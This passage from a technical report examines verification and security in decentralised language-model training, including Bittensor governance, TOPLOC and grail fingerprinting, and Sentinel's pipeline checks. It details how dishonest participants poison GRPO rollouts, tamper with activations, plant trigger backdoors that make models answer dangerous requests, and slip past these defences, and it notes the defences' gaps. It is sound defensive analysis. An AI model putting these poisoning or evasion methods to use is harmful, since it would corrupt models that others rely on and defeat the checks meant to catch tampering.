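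The peers also depended on Covenant AI, the company that ran the project, for the training code and the prepared data. If that data contained a poisoned text, honest peers would train on it and their updates would pass every check. The company also held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps when fewer peers took part than it had planned for, and cut the size of the shared updates by about a third when progress later stalled. Peers who ignored such changes would no longer have matched the validator and would have lost their payments.

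Validators' influence depends on stake, so it matters how many people hold it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of about 121,000 wallets across all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together have controlled a majority of the stake.

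Those percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include miners (Bittensor's name for participants who do the AI work), who have less need for a large stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held about 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own several and one validator can hold stake on behalf of many. Lui and Sun found that validators' rewards closely followed their stake, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. Miners' rewards correlated with other participants' ratings of their work at only 0.10 to 0.30.

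The study covers all of Bittensor and does not show that anyone took over Covenant's subnet. It also describes an older version of the network, because its data end the day before Bittensor introduced a separate token for each subnet and began to let the market influence how much each subnet receives. Bittensor changed that mechanism again in November 2025, and xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, reports another change in August 2026 to how validators support subnets. Ownership may still be concentrated. In May 2026, Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* found that the top 20 to 50 holders in many subnets owned most of the tokens. Gaspar, a strategist at the trading firm FalconX, declares a financial interest in Bittensor.

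Gauntlet divides a subnet's payment among its peers but doesn't set the size of that payment, which depends on the market and on the subnet's owner, who can destroy the tokens meant for miners. According to Gaspar, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of these tokens in April 2026. If the payment is close to zero, peers have little reason to work honestly, even if Gauntlet measures improvement perfectly.

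### The operator's exit and its successor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after releasing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of a supposedly decentralised network. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, deprecated their infrastructure, removed the team's power to moderate its own channels, and sold tokens to pressure the company. He said Covenant AI would continue its decentralised training work elsewhere.

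Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder could, because Covenant's subnets were not running. He said the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not address the claim that he controls the three-member group that approves changes to the network.

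Gaspar considers many of the allegations dispelled, but Steeves did not answer the one that matters most to anyone relying on the network. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* supports part of that allegation. Only approved operators can add blocks to the chain, one foundation runs all of their machines, and only the three-member group, called the Triumvirate, can upgrade the software. This does not prove that Steeves controls the group, but it does mean that Covenant-72B's open participation rested on a blockchain whose rules a few parties could change. In May 2026, Gaspar said the target for decentralised governance was the end of that year, but a roadmap that Steeves published in June put full decentralisation at around December 2027.

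Covenant AI had published the weights under an open licence, so the model remained available after the company left. But the company sold all its subnet tokens, and Gaspar reports that their prices fell by as much as 40 per cent almost at once. Peers who had kept their earnings in those tokens lost money because of a dispute unrelated to the quality of their work.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model card, describes a different kind of contest that Subnet 3 later ran to produce the model. From 2 June to 10 August 2026, miners took the current best model, trained it further by any method they chose, and submitted the whole model as a challenger. Both models then processed the same texts, which the network picked using a hash from the block that recorded the submission, so the challenger could not prepare for them. The challenger won only if a statistical test showed with high confidence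 that its average loss was lower by at least 0.0015. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 comparisons. Steeves is the first author of the accompanying technical report.

This contest measures improvement more carefully than Gauntlet does, since every winner passes a direct comparison on identical texts. It still measures only average loss, and winning on average loss did not always mean a better model. The operators name the 191st champion as the best, although later ones had won their own duels. A malicious winner can also do more damage than a malicious peer in Covenant-72B, because a Teutonic winner supplies every weight in the model that the next challengers start from, while a Covenant-72B peer supplied a share of each update.

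The model has about 8.6 billion weights, and dendriteholdings reports a score of 75.3 per cent on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced that result. Miners could train on any data, and the operators have not documented any check for benchmark questions in it, so some of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

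## Checks on generated text in decentralised reinforcement learning

Peers in Covenant-72B did the training, which takes a lot of computation for anyone else to repeat. Reinforcement learning divides the work so that it is easier to check. The model generates answers to questions, a reward function scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers, which researchers call rollouts, takes most of the computation. A project can therefore send that step to machines it does not trust and keep the training on its own machines.

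*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run at Prime Intellect. The team trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. In each round, volunteers' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 questions, and Prime Intellect's own cluster used the 4,096 answers to update the model eight times. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so volunteers supplied roughly 82 per cent of the total.

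Sending out each new 62-gigabyte checkpoint took 14 minutes on average, so workers generated answers with weights that were at least two rounds old. This probably did little harm, because in a trial with a smaller model, answers up to four rounds old worked as well as fresh ones. The finished model scored 78.8 per cent on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 76.6 per cent for QwQ-32B, but was slightly worse than QwQ-32B at following instructions.

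### How the trainer learns from a group of answers

INTELLECT-2 used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. An answer with reward r gets an advantage of

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, including those that had nothing to do with getting it right. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

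### One pass over a finished text

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. A verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the positions in parallel and read the weights once. Wang and colleagues use this shortcut in VeriLLM and estimate that verification takes about 1 per cent of the original generation time.

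Verification saves time mostly by reducing memory traffic, since the verifier does about as much arithmetic as the worker that generated the text. A worker that generates many answers at once already uses each read of the weights for all of them, so the advantage may be smaller in a busy network. In INTELLECT-2, checking typically took less than a minute, partly because the validators tested only a random sample of workers' submissions.

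### How TOPLOC fingerprints a model

Each INTELLECT-2 worker shows which model it ran by sending fingerprints of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to a prediction. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. After every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. It uses the largest because rounding affects them relatively little, whereas small ones often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error.

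The worker then packs these values and their positions into the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the fingerprint keeps only two activations, 9 at position 1 and 5 at position 3. The line y = 11 − 2x passes through both points, so the worker sends 11 and −2. A verifier that runs the same model finds its own largest activations at positions 1 and 3, and the line gives matching values there. A verifier that runs a different model might find 8 at position 0 and 6 at position 4, where the line gives 11 and 3. A real fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations for 32 tokens.

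As in replayed training, the verifier must tolerate differences between honest machines. But these differences cannot build up over the run, because every answer starts from a published checkpoint. TOPLOC first compares the exponents, which give the rough size of each number, and then the remaining digits. It rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.

| What the worker ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
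|---|---|
| The named model on another type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| The named model with different attention software | At most 28 |
| The named model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheats in their tests. But they chose the limits after examining these same measurements, so the result shows a wide gap between honest and dishonest runs rather than an error rate for new conditions. Most of the tests used answers of 512 tokens, while INTELLECT-2 allowed about 32,000, and rounding differences grow somewhat as an answer gets longer. Ong and colleagues also warn that slight fine-tuning is hard to detect. Using 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones is also hard to detect, and a lazy worker would want that saving.

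Producing the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1 per cent. By comparison, Ong and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take 23 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. Proving a single pass over the whole text, as zkLLMPoT does, would take far less time.

TOPLOC needs a verifier that everyone trusts to report the result. VeriLLM instead draws a panel of verifiers at random, and Wang and colleagues argue that one honest member is enough. But if the others approve a false answer, the honest member has to expose it with a zero-knowledge proof, so the guarantee depends on someone having the resources to produce one. Wang and colleagues tested the comparison of activations on only one model, which has 7 billion weights.

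### Checking who chose the words

A valid fingerprint shows that somebody ran the named model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could generate the answer with a smaller model, then run the named model over it once. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check the probability the named model gives each token. Most of these probabilities are near 1 if that model generated the text, but a second cluster appears near 0 if a small model did. To stop workers from saving computation by cutting answers short, the validators also require each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1. Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates for these tests.

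To stop workers from picking easy questions, the network selects each worker's questions using a seed computed from the worker's address, the step number and the number of answers the worker has already submitted. A worker whose file fails any check loses its stake and its place in the run.

Together, the checks are evidence that the text probably came from the named model, in answer to the assigned question. They are weaker evidence that the answer was right. The workers ran the programming tests themselves, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only require the reported rewards to lie within set bounds. A worker that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would meet that requirement.

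### How grail-v0 checks and pays its miners

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system on Bittensor, in which miners write answers and a central trainer updates the model. Its validators recompute the rewards, which closes the gap in checking them. In the main test, training raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 12.7 to 47.6 per cent. An ordinary centralised run did about as well, though Templar Research compared only one run of each.

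Grail's fingerprint is a 4-byte sketch of the 32 largest activations at each of 16 positions. The miner rounds each activation to a coarse scale, multiplies it by a random number and adds up the results. Templar Research calculates that a forger has a 1 in 2^148 chance of guessing all 16 sums. That figure assumes all possible sums are equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero. At the loosest tolerance, a forger who always guessed zero would be right at least 1.3 per cent of the time for each sum, which raises the chance of guessing all 16 to at least about 1 in 2^100. Guessing is still impractical, but a forger doesn't need to guess if it can run the right model over someone else's text.

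Templar Research found miners doing this in its early deployment. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include the solution, so the model no longer had to reason its way to it. Both attacks passed the fingerprint check because the activations came from the right model. Grail now examines the least probable tenth of the tokens, both over the whole answer and near its start. Honest answers sometimes fail this test, so a miner loses its place only if many of its sampled answers fail. A single bad fingerprint, by contrast, brings a ban of about two hours. Templar Research also reports that some large models produce a cluster of improbable tokens even when they generate the text themselves, so a limit tuned on one model could reject honest work from another. Templar Research does not claim to have ruled out every way of using a small model to draft the text.

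Grail works in windows of about six minutes, and the trainer uses each window's answers during the next window, while the validators are still checking them. Templar Research argues that a cheater can affect only one window before a ban, and found that this did not destabilise training. But a model can learn undesirable behaviour even when training is stable, and a ban does not undo the updates already made using the cheater's answers.

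Grail pays each miner in proportion to the fourth power of its share of the answers. A miner with 40 per cent of the answers would earn eight times as much as two miners with 20 per cent each would earn combined, so splitting into several identities reduces a miner's earnings much more than under Gauntlet's squared scores. The rule also leaves small miners with almost nothing. One A100 GPU running the standard software produced about 128 answers per window, while the top miner produced more than 7,000 and would therefore earn about nine million times as much. If small miners leave, a few large ones will write most of the training text, and one dishonest miner could then supply a large share of it.

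Neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail appears to take work from untrusted machines in late 2026. INTELLECT-2's training runs lasted two weeks in 2025. Grail's code is in Covenant AI's public repository, but Bittensor's co-founder said the company's subnets were no longer running when it left the network. It is unclear whether Covenant AI has restarted grail elsewhere.

### Genuine answers that a worker has selected

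A language model picks tokens partly at random, so it can give many answers to the same question. INTELLECT-2's seed determines which question a worker gets, but not which of those answers the worker submits.

Suppose the model recommends a particular software library in 5 per cent of its correct answers. A worker could generate many more answers than the network asked for, then submit only correct ones that recommend the library and wrong ones that don't. The model would have generated every answer, so they would all pass the checks on fingerprints, token probabilities and endings. But GRPO would train the model to recommend the library more often, because within the group only the correct answers do so. The worker would have to generate about 160 correct answers to find eight that recommend the library, so this sabotage takes much more computation than honest work.

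A miner can also save money by selecting which answers to submit. Grail pays by the number of answers, so a miner could abandon any that run long and start again. The trainer would then get too few long answers, even though every answer it received was genuine.

### Poisoning a shared training run

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what dishonest participants can do to GRPO. Their setting has no central trainer, and each participant trains its own copy of the model on everyone's answers. They distinguish horizontal sharing, in which every participant answers the same questions and contributes some of the answers in each group, from vertical sharing, in which each participant answers different questions and supplies whole groups.

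Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks and two defences on models with 1.5 billion weights. In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious and supplied 25 per cent of the answers. It needed no access to the other participants' machines. Its answers reached the correct result, and so earned the full reward, but also contained something harmful. Because GRPO reinforces every token in a successful answer, the honest participants' models learned the harmful part too. Within 20 iterations, it could appear in more than 60 per cent of their answers.

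| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers after about 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Loading an outside code library | In more than half of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | In about 90 per cent of relevant cases | Failed | Failed at first, but the models unlearned it after about 50 iterations |
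| Overlong answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The token check accepts an answer only if each token was among the model's 50 most likely at that point. It requires everyone to have the same model. It missed the false sum because "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". The judge is a separate 14-billion-weight model that checks each answer for errors or malicious content. It also rejected about a quarter of honest, high-quality solutions. A larger judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions, but let through 37 per cent of solutions containing the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for instance by writing answers that manipulate the judge.

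The overlong-answer attack is direct evidence that an attacker can succeed by selecting among the model's own answers. The attacker had the model write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward, so there was no foreign text to find. A model that learns to write overlong answers costs more to run, so Blagoev and colleagues class this as a denial-of-service attack. They suggest limiting answer length to suit the task. INTELLECT-2's reward already subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed its target length, so an answer 2,000 tokens too long lost 0.6 of a possible 1. Grail's trainer favours groups that earn more reward per token. Both rules should weaken this attack, but they would not help against selection for some other trait.

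The attacker's share of the answers mattered much less under vertical sharing. Horizontal attacks failed when the attacker supplied very few answers, but vertical attacks remained nearly as effective because the attacker still controlled every answer in its own groups. INTELLECT-2 and grail both assign questions to individual workers, which is closer to the vertical arrangement. But their workers cannot choose the questions, and the false-sum attack depended on finding questions where 2 and 2 naturally came up. Keeping the correct answers secret did not help in the two attacks where Blagoev and colleagues tried it, because the attacker could usually use the model to work them out.

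Fixing the random numbers that each worker uses to pick tokens would be a stronger defence. If every machine also produced identical bits, as with Gensyn's RepOps, each question would have only one valid answer per seed, and a verifier could check every token in one parallel pass. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. A worker could no longer choose among several valid answers, but it could still withhold an answer it disliked, so the network would have to penalise missing answers.

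### The trainer and the reward function

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect ran the training cluster, the validators, the servers that distributed the weights and the service that admitted workers. A dishonest trainer could ignore the volunteers' answers or add a backdoor during an update, and none of the checks on workers would reveal it. This arrangement is acceptable for an organisation that trains its own model and only needs more computing power. The client with no hardware would have to hire a trainer as well as workers. Once that trainer has committed to the answers it received, its updates are ordinary training steps, so Verde's method could in principle settle a dispute about them.

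Everyone also relies on the reward function. INTELLECT-2 gave a program credit only if it passed all its tests, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorise the public tests. A program can pass every test and still do something harmful that no test covers. An honest worker may unknowingly submit such a program, and the trainer will reinforce it as a correct answer.

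## Checks when each participant holds part of the model

Every worker in INTELLECT-2 and every peer in Covenant-72B needed enough memory for the whole model. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting the hardware for one Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour. Pipeline parallelism removes this memory requirement by cutting the model into stages (groups of consecutive layers) and giving each participant one stage. A participant with one of four stages of the client's model would store about 24 gigabytes instead of 96.

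The drawback of splitting the model is that participants can no longer test it themselves. Gauntlet's scoring, for example, requires running the whole model, which a participant holding only a quarter of the layers cannot do.

### One text through four stages

Suppose each of four stages has a single weight and multiplies the number it receives by that weight. The input is 1 and the correct output is 2. Each stage sends its result, the activation, to the next. The last stage compares the final output with the correct one and starts the backward pass. Each stage then uses the gradient it receives to work out how to change its weight, and passes a gradient back to the previous stage.

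In the right-hand columns, stage 2 sends −1 instead of 1.

| Stage | Weight | Honest activation | Honest gradient for the weight | Activation after the attack | Gradient after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 2 (attacker) | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −1 | The attacker decides |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 15 |

The other three participants calculate correctly, but stages 3 and 4 now change their weights five times too much, and stage 1 changes its weight in the wrong direction. A verifier who repeated stage 3's work using the activation it received would find no mistake.

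When every peer has the whole model, a network can limit such damage by comparing updates. If five peers propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50 to the same weight, the median is 1.0 and the bad proposal has almost no effect. This doesn't work for activations, because each belongs to a particular text. The next stage needs the activations for that text, and the median of activations from five different texts wouldn't represent any of them.

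In practice, several workers hold copies of each stage and regularly average their weights. A median or similar rule can protect that averaging against a worker who submits bad weights. Such a rule doesn't help much if false activations have already misled the honest workers. When texts take random routes through the pipeline, one attacker's activations can reach every copy of the next stage.

### What Sentinel watches

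Lu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a second worker repeat every job, which exposes the attackers but halves the speed of training. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs less computation. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet in this way.

Sentinel places trusted verifiers between the stages, and every activation and gradient passes through them. The verifiers don't repeat any of the work. For each stage, they keep a running average of the activations,

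m ← βm + (1 − β)h,

where h is the latest average over the workers that hold the stage. With β at 0.9, each new batch contributes a tenth. The verifiers keep a similar average for the gradients, with β at 0.8.

They then measure how far each worker's numbers are from the running average. Suppose the average is (2, −1, 3, 1). An honest worker might send (1.8, −0.9, 3.1, 1.2), which differs by a mean of 0.15 per number. A worker who flips every sign would send (−1.8, 0.9, −3.1, −1.2), which differs by a mean of 3.5 per number. Sentinel also counts how many signs differ, compares the two sets of numbers after rescaling them, and compares their overall distributions. Any one of these four measures is enough to flag a worker.

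The threshold adapts to recent training. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the distances over the last 100 steps, the verifier flags a distance Γ when

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

With quartiles of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 and the usual starting value of k = 1.5, it would flag any distance of 0.28 or more. It adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1 per cent. Five flags or a single extreme deviation lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one flag.

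When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the verifiers at later stages so that they don't blame honest workers for false activations from an earlier stage. Those verifiers disregard the affected batch and replace its gradients with the running average during the backward pass.

Sentinel requires the client to trust the verifiers and the workers in the first and last stages. The warm-up that sets the first averages must include only honest workers, and it lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most tests. Malicious workers must make up less than half of any stage. If more than half the workers in a stage look abnormal at once, Sentinel treats this as a change in the data and clears their flags.

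### What the F1 scores mean for workers

Most of the tests used a Llama model with 0.6 billion weights, split into 16 stages with eight workers per stage. The attackers sent constants, random numbers, old results, or correct results with added noise or flipped signs. Without verification, workers who sent zeros as activations raised the model's final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. With Sentinel, the final loss was 3.81, and Sentinel removed the attackers after six or seven steps.

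Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise detection with the F1 score. If a verifier catches C attackers, misses M and excludes E honest workers, then

F1 = 2C/(2C + M + E).

A score of 90 per cent can therefore mean that attackers were missed, workers were wrongly excluded, or both. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of workers.

| Test | F1 | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Honest workers excluded |
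|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to activations, 128 workers | 88.0% | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed attacks, C4 web text | 87.8% | 36 | 3 | 7 |
| Mixed attacks, FineWeb web text | 86.7% | 36 | 3 | 8 |
| Mixed attacks, OpenWebText | 89.5% | 34 | 5 | 3 |
| Noise added to activations, 256 workers | 40.8% | 20 | 58 | 0 |

The paper's introduction claims F1 scores consistently above 90 per cent. Scores exceeded that level in 16 of the 24 tests in which all the attackers used the same method, but not in the more realistic tests with mixed attacks. In the mixed test on C4, about one in six of the workers Sentinel excluded was honest. In a network that pays its workers, these honest workers would lose their income.

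Sentinel's results were less consistent on larger models. With 1.2 billion weights, it caught every worker who sent old activations, but excluded five honest workers for every three attackers. Excluding everyone in the attacked stages would have given the same result, because each had five honest workers and three attackers. With 4 billion weights and 176 workers, Sentinel missed 31 per cent of attackers in a mixed test, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

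Sentinel caught none of the attackers who flipped the signs of gradients, whether they flipped every sign or only 1 per cent of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks it misses do much less damage than those it catches, and a plot of more than 75 tests supports this. The missed attacks still raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. At a loss of 3.99, the model typically gives the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability than it would without the attack.

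The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the running averages and imitated them while gradually drifting away. Sentinel caught them all, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one strategy, devised by the people who built the defence.

### The convergence guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem about what undetected attackers can do. Over T steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

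(L₀ − L\*)/(αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²)/α,

where L₀ is the starting loss, L\* is a lower limit on the loss, σ² measures the ordinary noise from using small batches, and ζ is the largest error that undetected attackers can cause in the gradient. The constants α, C and D depend on the optimiser's settings and how sharply the loss curves. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. Training therefore settles near a point where the loss stops falling, and how near depends on Sentinel's threshold, since ζ is proportional to it.

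The theorem assumes that the threshold is fixed, that attackers are a minority in every stage, and that nobody cheats when workers average their weights. It covers a simpler optimiser than the one used in the experiments. It also assumes a limit on how much each stage can magnify an error, and these limits multiply across stages. If each of 14 later stages could double an error, it could grow by a factor of 16,384, so the guarantee could hold and still permit a great deal of damage.

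The proof also assumes, without justification, that every false activation that escapes detection is within a certain distance of the true one. It shows only the converse, that every false activation within that distance escapes detection. If the running average is (2, 2), for example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same mean absolute difference from it, so that measure would not detect an attacker who swapped them. Using four measures makes such swaps harder, but the proof does not show that it rules them out.

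Keeping attackers in the minority is difficult too. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random placement does so if there are enough workers, but their formula can't provide 99 per cent confidence for 16 stages of eight workers. In the mixed tests, the researchers made exactly three of the eight workers in each attacked stage malicious. If three-eighths of all 128 workers were malicious and the network placed them at random, about a third of the stages would have no honest majority.

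### A backdoor from a single stage

All of Sentinel's tests involve attackers who want to disrupt training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants training to succeed but also wants the finished model to answer dangerous requests whenever a prompt contains a trigger.

In the experiment, a safety-trained Llama model with 1 billion weights was fine-tuned on conversations about finance. The model was split into four stages, and the attacker held only the second. The attacker knew the original model and where it was split, but could not read the prompts or answers and did not control the training data.

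A separate safety model judged the answers to dangerous requests kept out of training. The attacked model complied with 94 per cent of these requests when they contained the trigger, compared with about 20 per cent after fine-tuning without an attack. The loss on ordinary text was almost the same in both cases. After further safety training, the attacked model still complied with more than 60 per cent of the requests that contained the trigger.

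The attack shows that someone who holds a few middle layers, and never sees any text, can choose what the model learns. But it was tested on one small model, with one participant holding the whole second stage. A single attacker would have less influence in a network where eight workers hold copies of each stage and average their weights, which Ersoy and colleagues did not test.

No one has published a test of Sentinel against this attack either. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that Sentinel does not address, and Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. It is therefore unknown whether Sentinel would work, but there are reasons to doubt it. Sentinel looks for unusual activations, and a backdoor that barely changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text may also barely change its activations on that text. If the attacker is the only worker in its stage,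 Sentinel's running average will also follow whatever the attacker does. The argument that missed attacks are nearly harmless is not reassuring here, because it is based on the loss on ordinary text.

Repeating the stage's work is a more promising check. The attacker has to tamper with the weights it holds, so a second worker who started from the same weights and followed the program would get different results. With reproducible software, a referee like Verde's could then find the first incorrect operation.

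### Adapters that the receiver can question

Backdoors are easier to find when participants can run what they exchange. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* by Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), every participant has the whole original model and fine-tunes it with LoRA on private data, such as medical records. Each participant sends its adapter, the small set of matrices that LoRA adds, to its neighbours in the network and averages the adapters it receives with its own.

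In this study, the attacker wants other people's models to refuse any request that contains a trigger. A single attacker among 16 participants could spread this backdoor to models that had never been trained on a poisoned example. On average, the backdoor worked on the attacker's neighbours 48 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model and data. In one setting, the rate reached 78 per cent for the worst-affected honest participant.

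The defence, Chorus, has each receiver add the adapter to the original model and prompt it. In one test, the prompt includes an example of the model refusing a harmless request that contains an unusual word, followed by another harmless request with the same word. Models with a refusal backdoor are far more likely than clean ones to copy the refusal, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. All receivers run this test, and they reject the adapter if most of them see refusals in more than a quarter of their prompts.

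The other test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. Receivers pool the refusals that the adapter produces without being shown an example. Each receiver then shows the adapter one of these refusals and measures how much this raises the probability that the adapter repeats it. The probability rises a lot for a clean model, but less for a model that has memorised the sentence, because it was already likely to produce it. In the main experiment, one test missed 10 per cent of the attacker's adapters and the other missed 8 per cent, but together they missed none.

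With Chorus, the backdoor worked on the attacker's neighbours at most 2.2 per cent of the time. This is within 0.6 percentage points of the rate when the researchers told the honest participants who the attacker was. Chorus rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. AlignIns, an existing method that Biswas and colleagues adapted for comparison, looks for unusual patterns in the numbers themselves, much as Sentinel does. It rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

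These results cannot be compared directly with the 60 per cent in Ersoy and colleagues' study, because one backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests and the other makes it answer dangerous ones. Both of Chorus's tests check for refusals, so they would need redesigning to detect the second kind of backdoor. Chorus also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest.

A worker in a pipeline can't question a neighbour's part of the model in this way, because four layers from the middle of a model don't output text. Someone who collected all the stages could assemble the model, test it and perhaps discover a backdoor. They would still have to find out which stage had introduced it and how much training to discard.

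### What IOTA and Pluralis check in practice

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline system on Bittensor in which a validator secretly picks a worker at random, copies its starting weights and repeats part of its training to check it. Workers earn a fixed amount for each backward pass. They have to follow the prescribed program exactly, so unlike Covenant-72B's peers, they can't earn more by finding a better way to train.

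One validator can follow only one worker at a time. If ten validators each follow a different one of 100 workers, a worker who cheats during a single period has a 90 per cent chance of going unobserved. The validator's comparison is also approximate. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) get a perfect score of 1 although one is twice the other, so this measure alone would miss a worker who doubled every activation. Quinque and colleagues describe a way to estimate each worker's effect on the loss by comparing many routes through the pipeline, but they left it out of the first release.

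IOTA opened to anyone in June 2025 with a planned model of 15 billion weights. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos builds the system, writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks. The team then spent months on a model a tenth of the size. Its largest run since, Orion-100B, split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages on 48 rented GPUs in five American data centres. The run lasted about two days, and Macrocosmos says it has yet to add untrusted participants at that scale. Orion-100B is therefore evidence that the pipeline can be fast enough, but not that its checks work. A smaller public network, Train at Home, accepts people's own machines.

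Pluralis has completed a much longer open run, which Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* dates to May 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The model has 8.6 billion weights in seven stages, and its final loss was close to that of a conventional run.

A central service called the Authorizer controlled who could join. It checked each newcomer's software package and assigned the machine to a stage that was short of workers. Pluralis also monitored each machine's GPU use, network traffic and gradients, which helps to find faulty machines and may deter casual cheats. But an owner can change the program after the machine joins, so the software check does not show what the machine computes later. Sentinel's theorem also assumes random placement, whereas the Authorizer placed newcomers where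 they were needed. An attacker with several machines might be able to wait for openings in the same stage.

Pluralis Research's *Agora*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes defences against hostile participants as "not yet implemented", although the company's researchers had published Sentinel two months earlier. The success of Pluralis-8B therefore shows that an open pipeline can cope with slow connections and with machines that join and leave without warning, but it is little evidence of whether one can withstand deliberate attacks.

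Sentinel may have become harder to add since Pluralis-8B. In that run, coordinating machines passed activations from one stage to the next, and Dolatabadi and colleagues had planned to run the verifiers on those machines with little overhead. In September 2026, Pluralis tested a new design on a 13-billion-weight model. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* explains that workers now send activations directly to each other, and a central service only helps them find one another. Workers sign the records they send to that service, which shows who wrote a record but not whether the work behind it was correct. To use Sentinel, Pluralis would have to route activations through trusted machines again or have workers send copies to a verifier.

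## Attacks that correct computation does not rule out

Sentinel, Verde and random audits all check for departures from the agreed computation. A model can have a backdoor even when every training step follows that computation, because somebody may have chosen the data, the random numbers or the program to put it there. Suppose a client receives a valid proof that her declared program, starting from the committed weights and data, produced her 8-billion-weight model. Even if the proof system is sound and its equations contain no mistakes, the proof does not rule out such a backdoor.

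### A few hundred documents among millions

The data are the easiest of these to tamper with, because developers take most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

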